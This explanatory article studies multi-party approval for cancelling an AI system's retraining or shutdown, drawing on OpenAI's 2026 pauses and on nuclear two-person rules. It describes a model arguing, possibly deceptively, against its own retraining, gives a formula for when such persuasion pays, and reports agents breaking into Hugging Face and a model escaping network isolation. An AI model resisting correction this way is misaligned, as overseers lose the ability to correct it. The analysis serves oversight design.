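# Requiring Several People to Approve a Decision to Spare an AI from Correction

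## What does it mean to spare an AI from correction, and who decides it now?

Multi-party approval of decisions to spare an AI is a proposed safeguard in AI safety. It applies only when a developer has decided to shut down, retrain or restrict an AI system because of how the system behaves, and someone then considers cancelling the measure. Under the proposal, no single person may cancel it, and a set number of people must agree. The idea borrows from older practice, most famously the handling of nuclear weapons, where two authorised people have to act together. The new source of pressure is the AI system itself, which can produce arguments that may talk a person out of correcting it if they are good enough.

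### Correction, sparing and corrigibility

Suppose a company tests a new coding model before release and finds that, in several trials, the model goes outside the folders it has permission to use. The company schedules retraining for the following week. When the engineer in charge asks the model about the failures, it says retraining is unnecessary because the test environment mislabeled two folders, the permission notice was ambiguous, and more training would probably damage skills that customers want. The engineer has the authority to cancel the training run.

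The correction in this case is retraining, but the term also covers shutting down, pausing, restricting or withdrawing a system because of how it behaves. A decision to spare an AI cancels, delays or weakens a correction that would otherwise go ahead. If the engineer puts the retraining off by a month while customers use the model, she has spared it for that month. Replacing the retraining with an extra line in the model's instructions would spare it most of the correction.

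Either choice can be a mistake. If she believes the model but the labels were right, she has made a wrongful sparing, and a model that ignores permissions reaches customers. If she retrains the model when the labels really were wrong, she has made a wrongful correction. The company then pays for an unnecessary training run and may spoil a sound model. A rule that makes sparing harder will usually prevent some wrongful sparings but cause some wrongful corrections. How worthwhile that is depends partly on how often a failed test reflects a real fault in the model.

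An AI is corrigible if it does not resist or undermine correction by the people entitled to correct it. A corrigible model can still point out problems with a correction. A model that truthfully reports two wrong labels, and then accepts retraining if the engineer still wants it, helps its overseers and remains corrigible. But a model that invents the wrong labels, or leaves out the trials in which the labels were right, undermines the correction by misleading the person in charge of it. A model could also fall between these cases by giving only true reasons but selecting them to get the retraining cancelled. The engineer may see much the same text in all of these cases, so she cannot tell from a persuasive defence whether the model is corrigible.

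Developers' risk categories come close to naming this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Retraining is a modification, so a model that could reliably talk its overseers out of retraining it would fit the definition, even without hacking any system. The framework treats harmful manipulation as a separate category, and its examples, influence operations and election interference, target the public rather than the model's overseers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, has another category for models that undermine the safeguards placed on them, for instance through deception or by colluding with the models that monitor them.

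Why would an AI gain from changing its overseers' minds? The usual argument needs no malice and no fear of being switched off. Suppose training has left the coding model with some objective, such as getting its work accepted. Retraining may change that objective, and a model with a changed objective will probably do less to serve the present one. Let *K* be how well the present objective fares if the company keeps the model as it is, and *R* how well it fares after retraining. Let *q* be the chance that arguing gets the retraining cancelled, and *c* the cost of trying, such as the closer scrutiny that a suspicious defence might bring. By the measure of the present objective, arguing pays whenever

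*q* × (*K* − *R*) > *c*.

Text takes little effort to produce, so *c* may be small, in which case even a modest chance of success is enough to satisfy the inequality. The inequality also distinguishes safeguards that people tend to group together. Training for corrigibility aims to remove the model's stake in the outcome, which is the difference between *K* and *R*. Monitoring raises *c*. Requiring several approvers affects only *q* and leaves in place whatever incentive the model had.

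The argument assumes that the model has a fairly stable objective and takes its own retraining into account, which is open to dispute for any given system. But a model with no such objective, trained on people's ratings of its answers, could still produce a convincing defence because convincing answers earned high ratings. Either way, the engineer would need to find out whether the memo is true.

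### The proposal, and two expectations about it

Under multi-party approval, the engineer's signature is no longer enough to spare the AI from retraining. The company appoints several approvers, say three, and decides whether two of them or all three must agree. In this proposal, the retraining goes ahead by default if too few agree. The rule applies only to dropping a correction and does not address who may order one.

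Supporters expect this to offer protection because more people have to be persuaded. The story about wrong labels may satisfy the engineer, who has worked with the model for months and would like to ship it, but not a security specialist who checks the folder list. People know different things and find different things odd. If approval must be unanimous, one approver who finds a false claim can stop the retraining from being cancelled.

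Sceptics expect the three approvers to be prone to the same mistakes, because they all read the same memo and test log, probably trained in similar fields, and work for a company that wants the release. If the engineer misses an error in the memo because she trusts the log, her colleagues may well miss it for the same reason. Such correlated errors make three approvals less reliable than they appear. Sharing the task may also weaken each person's sense of responsibility for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The specialist might assume that the engineer has rerun the test, the engineer might assume that the specialist will, and a manager might sign because the other two have. The three might then do less checking in total than one engineer who knows that the decision is hers.

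Both expectations could be right in the same company, depending on the argument for sparing the AI. Anyone can easily check the claim that the labels were wrong, so the danger is that nobody will. The claim that retraining would damage valuable skills is hard to check beforehand, so extra approvers may add little beyond their opinions.

Approvers also have their own reasons to spare a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". When a model argues that retraining is unnecessary, the release schedule already gives an engineer a reason to agree, so the argument only has to provide a respectable justification.

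### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful case because it published dated accounts of several stops and restarts during 2026. Two other leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own frameworks, which may divide roles differently.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds a safety review before a model can advance from one stage to the next through research, internal use and public release. The advisory group may review such a step, and the board committee again has oversight. For Astra, its flagship model of autumn 2026, OpenAI also described a mandatory evaluation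 of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before wider use inside the company.

This is a good deal of review, but it doesn't require a minimum number of people to approve a decision to spare a model. Suppose the coding model belonged to OpenAI and the advisory group read the model's defence but still recommended retraining. Leadership could reject the recommendation, even if it was right. Under the proposed multi-party approval, the model could be spared only if enough approvers agreed. The board committee, too, mostly reviews what others have done. In 2024 OpenAI reported that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model, and would continue to receive regular reports about current and future models. Such review can uncover a wrongful decision to spare a model, though perhaps only after the model has been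 released.

Under the May 2026 framework, when OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This practice would help any approver. For the coding model, the company might record that it cancelled retraining because two labels were wrong, and that this reason would no longer hold if the model left its folders again under correct labels. Someone who had no part in the original decision could then check whether the reason still holds.

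The same framework names multi-party approval, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logging, as a control on access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Multi-party approval helps prevent theft and leaks because one dishonest or careless employee cannot reach the weights alone. A rule on access to weights does not settle who may call off a retraining, a decision that approvers could get wrong even if all of them were honest and careful.

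Whom the approvers report to matters as much as how many there are. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models pose severe risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson denied this and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those leaders could still disagree with one another, but three approvers chosen from under one manager would have the same deadlines and the same superior to satisfy, so their errors would probably be more alike than those of three strangers.

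Outsiders could loosen that tie, and OpenAI has begun to let some in. In November 2026 it announced "embedded assessors" from four AI safety and research organisations. Their stated purpose is to give people a clearer view of how developers evaluate and manage risk, so their job is to observe and report. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, explained that if an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted its assessors, they would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects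 to deepen the arrangement over time. An outside approver working under such limits would depend heavily on the information that the developer or the model selected for her.

### Stops and restarts in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models on internal research jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It wrote that it then reviewed the jobs one by one to determine whether each could safely resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.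 By 18 August, it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

The large run restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. The post names no person, committee or vote behind the decision, and neither August post states how many people must agree before paused work resumes. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the pause in the first person plural ("We have paused some frontier RL training"), which shows company support for the pause but little about who inside the company had a say. The 2025 framework suggests that the advisory group probably made a recommendation and leadership then decided, but the posts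 don't disclose whether this happened.

The restart is an imperfect example of sparing. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the hold on its successors was largely a precaution and only loosely a correction for their behaviour. OpenAI also says it ended the hold when the conditions for doing so were met. But somebody had to judge that they were met, and that judgement has the same effect as a decision to spare. The 2025 framework shows how important such a judgement can be. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The default is cautious, but the company that wants to resume development also decides whether the condition for resuming has been met. Deciding too early that it has would have the same effect as wrongly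 sparing the model.

A case closer to that of the coding model came in the autumn. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to get around its network isolation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's account of OpenAI's November post, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days as a result. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the folder test on a larger scale, and this time the correction stood. In the passage on the model in its November post, OpenAI doesn't say who approved this decision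 either.

Much smaller decisions to spare a model happen far more often, and OpenAI has published more about how those work. As its models use tools, automated monitors check their actions and any available reasoning. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Dismissing the alert therefore spares the model a pause. This is the closest of OpenAI's published procedures to the proposal, because the default is correction and people from several teams take part. However, OpenAI did not specify how many of the people it pages must agree that an alert is false. Thirty minutes is also little time to test an innocent explanation, particularly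 one that appears in the model's own reasoning.

For customers, the only approver can be the user, who is probably the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI explained in September that if the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues, while a task sent through the company's programming interface stops.

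IT之家 described a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not have to build its own off switch. A fast stop does not determine who may lift it or on what evidence.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A safety case gives approvers specific claims to challenge, which a general assurance does not, but it may repeat errors made by the people or AI systems that supplied its evidence. OpenAI expects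 its models to do most of its security work before long, so the people who approve a restart may increasingly be reading evidence that AI systems produced.

### Federal guidance and the nearest rule in law

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. ExecutiveGov noted that the practices are voluntary. They use the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence". They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so gets past the operator's limits. The case of the coding model outside its folders could count as one if the breach were serious enough.

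Two of the practices apply directly to sparing an AI from correction. Developers should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume it only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review. After an incident, they should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. They should also record the decision to resume and the risk they accepted. The summary mentions no minimum number of leaders, so one executive's approval would seem to be enough.

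The agencies advise developers to treat the outputs they monitor as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitors, and to verify key facts about an incident with humans and with models from outside the family that caused it. The advice about exploits is about software monitors, but it extends easily to an executive reading the coding model's memo, who could ask a person to inspect the folder labels before she considers anything the model wrote about them.

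The EU's AI Act does set a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), part of the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, an organisation using such software may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule takes effect once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. It does not cover systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can seriously harm a person, so the exception may remove the second check where it would be most useful.

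The parallel with sparing an AI is close in form. Nothing happens without two confirmations, just as the retraining goes ahead unless enough approvers agree. The word "separately" also rules out a second person who merely countersigns the first. The same article provides for a stop button or a similar procedure but sets no minimum number of people to use it, so halting the system can be easier than acting on its output. The cases differ in substance. A person can check a face match by comparing two images, and the software doesn't argue for its result. The coding model's approvers would have to judge claims about the model itself, some of which came only from the model.

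Writing such a rule is also easier than showing that it works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, confirming for example that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. Or researchers can observe overseers and measure whether they detect bad outputs and step in when they should. The checklist is cheap, but an arrangement that protects nobody may pass it. The experiment is expensive, and its result may not carry over to another setting. For the coding model, an experiment would mean giving the approvers a defence known to be false and counting how many sign.

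## What does the nuclear two-person rule prevent, and what does it leave open?

The nuclear two-person rule prevents anyone from performing a critical act with a nuclear weapon alone by requiring two authorised people. Its best-known users are the US Air Force officers who control the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile. Much of their procedure is public, partly because the Air Force handed a retired launch centre in South Dakota to the National Park Service. How well their procedure can serve as a model for people deciding whether to spare an AI from correction depends on what the officers check.

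### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The South Dakota centre, Delta-01, controlled ten missiles in silos miles away until the Air Force took them off alert in 1991. A commander and a deputy worked underground there, behind an eight-ton blast door. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of the site, a line on the floor outside the door marked the start of a "no-lone zone". Anyone who crossed it needed a companion trained to notice erratic behaviour or sabotage.

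At the start of a shift, each officer fastened a personal padlock to a red steel box above the deputy's console, so neither could open it alone. The box held the launch keys and the authenticators, which were sealed envelopes containing codes that a genuine launch order would match.

A launch would have begun with an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeakers. The officers would have unlocked the box and compared the code in the order with the code in the authenticator. (The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says they would have verified the message before opening the box, but the authenticator was inside it.) If both agreed that the codes matched, they would have entered the codes they had received into a panel that enabled the missiles, and each would have put a key into a switch. The commander would have read out codes for the deputy to verify and repeat, and then both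 would have turned their keys together. The switches were about 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both.

The two officers' key turns together counted as only one vote. A second vote had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post before any missile could launch. The two officers therefore could not have launched by themselves, even if both had turned traitor or one had forced the other at gunpoint. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the whole sequence took less than five minutes.

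Today's Minuteman III works much the same way. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force missile wing, that a crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which takes both hands of both officers. A launch still requires votes from two crews. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported after a February demonstration for journalists that crews work in pairs and confirm each step aloud.

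The crews also test the safeguards. University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes how an arriving crew checked the seals on the launch panels for tampering. Every day the crew also sent each missile an inhibit command, using the real code, to make sure they could still prevent a launch.

### Locks on the weapon and checks on the crew

A permissive action link is a lock on the weapon itself that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe, where American officials feared that a host country's forces might take control of the weapons. One early type had a five-number combination that two people could split, with one knowing only the first three numbers and the other only the last three. Later types shut down after a few wrong attempts.

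The Minuteman's enabling codes similarly provide a protection that a second officer cannot, because two insiders who act together would still lack a code. U.S. Air Force safety rules apply the same principle to the people who transport and install codes by barring any individual or single team from holding, at one time, a combination that reveals everything needed to launch.

The military resisted permissive action links for years, fearing that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, later said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros, and that crews' launch checklists included confirming this combination until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection,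 because Strategic Air Command worried more about failing to launch than about an unauthorised launch.

The other safeguard is the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens everyone who works directly with nuclear weapons. Candidates for missile crews go through a background investigation, a medical records review and an interview. Members who have already qualified can be suspended for trouble at home, bad debts or taking a medicine that causes drowsiness. They must report their own problems and watch for signs of problems in their colleagues. A temporary suspension does not count against them, which makes it easier to admit to a problem. Commanders have lost their jobs for running the program badly.

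A second person is required partly because screening will sometimes fail. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, told Stanford News (2017) that every US military service had at some time included a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers about the "halo effect", or assuming that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. It also cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

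### Checking an order and judging it

All these safeguards help the officers establish that an order came from someone entitled to give it. The president, who alone can authorise a launch, judges whether the order is wise. The two-person rule covers the crews who carry out the order, not the president's decision. If a president ordered a catastrophic launch for no good reason, the codes would match and the order would pass every check described so far.

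Major Harold Hering raised this problem in late 1973, while training as a Minuteman officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base. Richard Nixon was president, in the middle of the Watergate scandal. Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering out of training. At a board of inquiry, it argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the keys. Hering denied this. He said he had always been prepared to follow the order, though with a troubled conscience if nobody would tell him what checks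 existed on the president.

The Air Force had a serious reason for its position. It wants missiles that never launch without the president's order but always launch when the president gives one, since an enemy who doubted this might be less afraid to attack. A crew that stopped to debate the order would weaken the threat. Wiese reports two features that serve this second aim. Several launch centres together can override a centre that tries to block an authorised launch. The reliability programme removes people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who might launch without orders.

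The engineer in the earlier example received an argument from her coding model that it needs no retraining because two folders had the wrong labels. A missile officer in her place would only have to confirm that the request to cancel retraining came from someone with the authority to make it, but she and her fellow approvers must judge whether the argument is right. They could check the claim about the labels against a list of the correct ones, if somebody saved one before the test. That list would be the closest thing they have to a sealed authenticator, because a persuasive argument couldn't change whether the labels match. They have nothing comparable for checking the model's other claim, about damage to valuable skills.

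### What happened aboard B-59

The most famous story of an officer who did judge whether to use a nuclear weapon comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. In the usual account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and wanted to fire the torpedo, which required three officers to agree. The political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. The submarine surfaced without firing.

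Historians accept that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo on board and did not fire it. They dispute how close Savitsky, the captain, came to firing it and whether any rule required three officers to agree. The story comes largely from the memories of Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard, which were published about forty years later. Orlov said that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface after the captain had talked with Arkhipov and Maslennikov, which is not the same as a formal vote. Some fellow submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. Arkhipov himself said in 1997 that the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could easily have taken this for an attack.

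If the usual account is right, B-59 is much closer to multi-party approval for an AI than a Minuteman launch is. In that account, Arkhipov had the same poor information as the captain but came to a different conclusion, and under the rule his refusal was enough to stop the launch. If Orlov's version is closer to the truth, the captain could have acted alone, and a colleague's advice restrained him. Either way, one refusal is little evidence of how often a third officer would refuse.

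### How added safeguards can fail

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could introduce common causes of failure, that guards might rely on one another, and that people who feel protected might take greater risks.

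His example of a common cause is an aircraft engine. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. In a guard force, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers, and each new recruit increases the chance of hiring one.

Whether adding approvers makes a wrongful sparing easier depends on how many must agree. If all of them must agree to spare the coding model, adding a corrupt approver does not make a wrongful sparing easier, since the others can still refuse. If any two are enough, enlarging the group from two to five gives the model more people to try to win over, and it still needs only two. Approvers can also make the same honest mistakes, and such correlated errors matter a great deal in the mathematics of committees.

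A less visible failure occurs when each person relies on the others to check. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The teams that took the missiles out of storage, moved them, loaded them and flew them all missed chances to notice the warheads, and the weapons went without their required protection for about a day and a half. Each team could assume that an earlier one had checked. Psychologists have studied this tendency in experiments on shared responsibility, and the Minot case shows that it can also affect trained people handling nuclear weapons.

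Missile crews are a smaller example. One officer may sleep while the other keeps watch. In Wilderman's *Behind Blast Doors*, a retired major recalls that at Delta-01 the deputy slept from seven in the evening until three, and the commander from three until nine. Only one of them was awake for 14 hours of a 24-hour shift, although both had to be up to decode an incoming message. The rules require both to be awake whenever the blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that crews at Minot and at Malmstrom, in Montana, broke this rule in April and May 2013. The Air Force punished the commander and deputy in both cases, and the general in charge blamed poor discipline. The missiles were reportedly never at risk. The fences and armed guards above ground may have made an open door seem harmless. If so, the lapse also fits Sagan's point about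 people who feel protected.

For the coding model, this last danger could arise well before anyone votes. Managers who know that three people must approve any decision to spare a model may give it wider access during testing, assuming the approvers will deal with any trouble.

The strength of these effects is much less certain than their existence. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that no public data showed how strong they were. He reworked Sagan's illustration of guards relying on one another. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two together are 84 per cent effective, three slightly less, five only 56 per cent, and six 0 per cent. Bunn thought this implausible, given how many sites employ large guard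 forces. If each additional guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, their combined effectiveness rises to about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there well beyond a dozen guards.

The case for caution therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) doesn't provide it either. In the simulation, common causes made security worse as the guard force grew, and guards' reliance on one another wasted effort and worsened the damage. Greater risk-taking alone did not make adding guards backfire, though it left the system more exposed to a common cause. But Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity to supervise guards constant as their number rose, so each round of hiring made infiltrators more likely. An organisation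 that also expanded its supervision might do better.

Bunn also pointed out that more people make some protections possible. A larger guard force can keep a two-person rule at every critical post, which a small one may not have the staff to do. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people. He proposed learning more from mock attacks, in which teams with harmless weapons try to break into a site. The closest equivalent for approvers would be a test that slips a false defence of a model in among real ones.

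### What carries over to sparing an AI

The nuclear rule's ban on acting alone carries over most easily to AI. If cancelling the coding model's retraining takes two people, an engineer cannot do it alone, whether she has taken a bribe, wants to ship on Friday, or was persuaded by the model over a long evening's conversation. She has to bring the case to someone who was not part of that conversation. This removes the simplest way to wrongly spare the model, even if the second person is no better at spotting a false claim.

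Physical enforcement can also be adapted to software, with some work. The Air Force put the switches 12 feet apart so that it didn't have to rely on officers to remember that they needed a partner. Software can impose a similar limit, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, already lets customers require a set number of approvers from a named team before a protected operation runs. But a single person might control two accounts, and an administrator might be able to cancel the training job without using the approval system. If the AI can operate computers, it might also break into the approval system, a danger that missile crews don't face. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into places where their operators never meant them to go. Wiese notes that in most situations the missile complex has no connection to outside computer systems. An approval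 system would need similar separation from the model it makes decisions about, and regular tests, like the daily inhibit command, to confirm that the company can still carry out a correction.

Screening is also useful, but for different qualities. An approver whose bonus depends on the release, or who has become attached to the model by working closely with it, could stand aside for one decision without a mark on her record, as missile officers do when they take a strong medicine. The Air Force also screens out people who might hesitate over a valid order, but a company needs approvers who will hesitate when an argument is weak, so selecting them for steadiness and loyalty alone would be a mistake.

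A second officer protects against a lone traitor, but that protection does not extend to an honest mistake about an argument. One officer's treachery does not make the other a traitor, and neither can change the code in the envelope by talking about it. The engineer, however, can pass the model's argument to a colleague in good faith, perhaps stating it more clearly than the model did. Her colleague then faces the same persuasive case, strengthened by her endorsement.

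A refusal also has to count for more than it does in the missile force, where other crews can outvote one that blocks an authorised launch. Requiring unanimous approval to spare an AI lets a single refusal block the decision, but only if approvers can refuse without being punished for it. Hering lost his career over a question he asked in training, and an approver who expected similar treatment for holding up a release would have a strong reason to sign.

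## How much protection does each extra approver add?

If approvers are free to refuse, an extra one adds a lot of protection when she catches bad arguments that the others miss, but very little when she falls for the same ones. If three approvers each let through one bad argument in ten, the number that gets past all three can vary by a factor of nearly forty, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

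In the calculations below, an argument for sparing an AI is a bad case if the AI should be corrected and a sound case if it should be left as it is.

### If errors are independent

Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of being persuaded by a bad case. Out of 1,000 bad cases, the engineer in charge of the coding model would sign about 100. If the approvers' mistakes are unrelated, the security specialist would sign about 10 of those 100, and a manager would sign about one of those 10. Each extra approver therefore cuts the number of bad cases approved by a factor of ten, so five approvers would all sign only about one bad case in 100,000.

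These figures apply only when every approver has to agree. If any two of three approvers are enough, a bad case succeeds 2.8% of the time. If any two of five are enough, it succeeds 8.1% of the time, nearly as often as with a single approver.

Multiplying the approvers' individual chances of being persuaded is valid only if their judgments are independent, meaning that knowing a case persuaded the engineer doesn't help predict whether it will persuade the specialist. Keeping the approvers in separate rooms doesn't guarantee independence, because people who have never met can still make the same mistake.

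### If some bad cases are stronger than others

Engineers who build critical software have faced the same problem. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take a majority vote. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens if some inputs are harder than others.

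Their reasoning carries over to approvers. Let θ be the proportion of possible approvers whom a particular bad case would persuade. A clumsy case has a low θ and a clever one a high θ. If the company picks two approvers at random and they judge separately, the chance that the case persuades both is θ². Averaged over all bad cases, this gives

P(both persuaded) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both approvers fail if their errors are independent. The second measures how much bad cases differ in persuasiveness. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every bad case is equally persuasive. So two approvers drawn from the same pool will, on average, fail together at least as often as independence predicts, even if they never communicate.

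Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together, and a wider spread makes it larger. Suppose 5% of bad cases are strong and have a 90% chance of persuading each approver, while the rest have a 5.8% chance. The average is still 10%, so a company that tested its approvers one at a time would see no difference from the first example. But a bad case now persuades every approver about 4.4% of the time when there are two, 3.7% when there are three, and 3.0% when there are five.

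The second approver prevents more than half of the wrongful sparings that a single approver would allow. The third reduces the rate of wrongful sparings by only 0.7 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth together reduce it by about the same amount. A bad case that two approvers have signed is probably one of the strong ones, because almost all the weak cases have already failed, and a third approver will sign it about 84% of the time.

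Real programs might show a similar pattern. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs makes failures about 100 times rarer, while the formula that assumes independent failures predicts more than 100,000 times. Reducing the failure rate to below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, rather than the five that formula predicts.

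The comparison with software leaves out that an AI may be able to choose its argument. If it can always find a strong one, the 95% of bad cases that are weak no longer matter. It then persuades a single approver 90% of the time, both of two 81%, all of three 73% and all of five 59%. A two-of-three rule is worse than a single approver here, because it lets the strong case through 97% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where adding programs to a majority vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

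### Programs that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. The best-known experiment came a year later, in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been tested on several million cases.

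Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In a first analysis, all of the shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from students being taught together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision the program used. More than one student overlooked one of the ways that three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts. They also suggested that testing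 may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

That second suggestion raises a concern about how approvers are chosen. If a company selects people who did well on past cases, it will weed out those with unusual blind spots, and the blind spots that remain may be the ones nearly everybody has.

Knight and Leveson's experiment concerned one small program. They claimed only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it never works. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. For approvers, the relevant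 finding is that working separately does not make errors independent. The factor of ten applies to those programs, and we can infer little from it about how often people would fall for the same argument.

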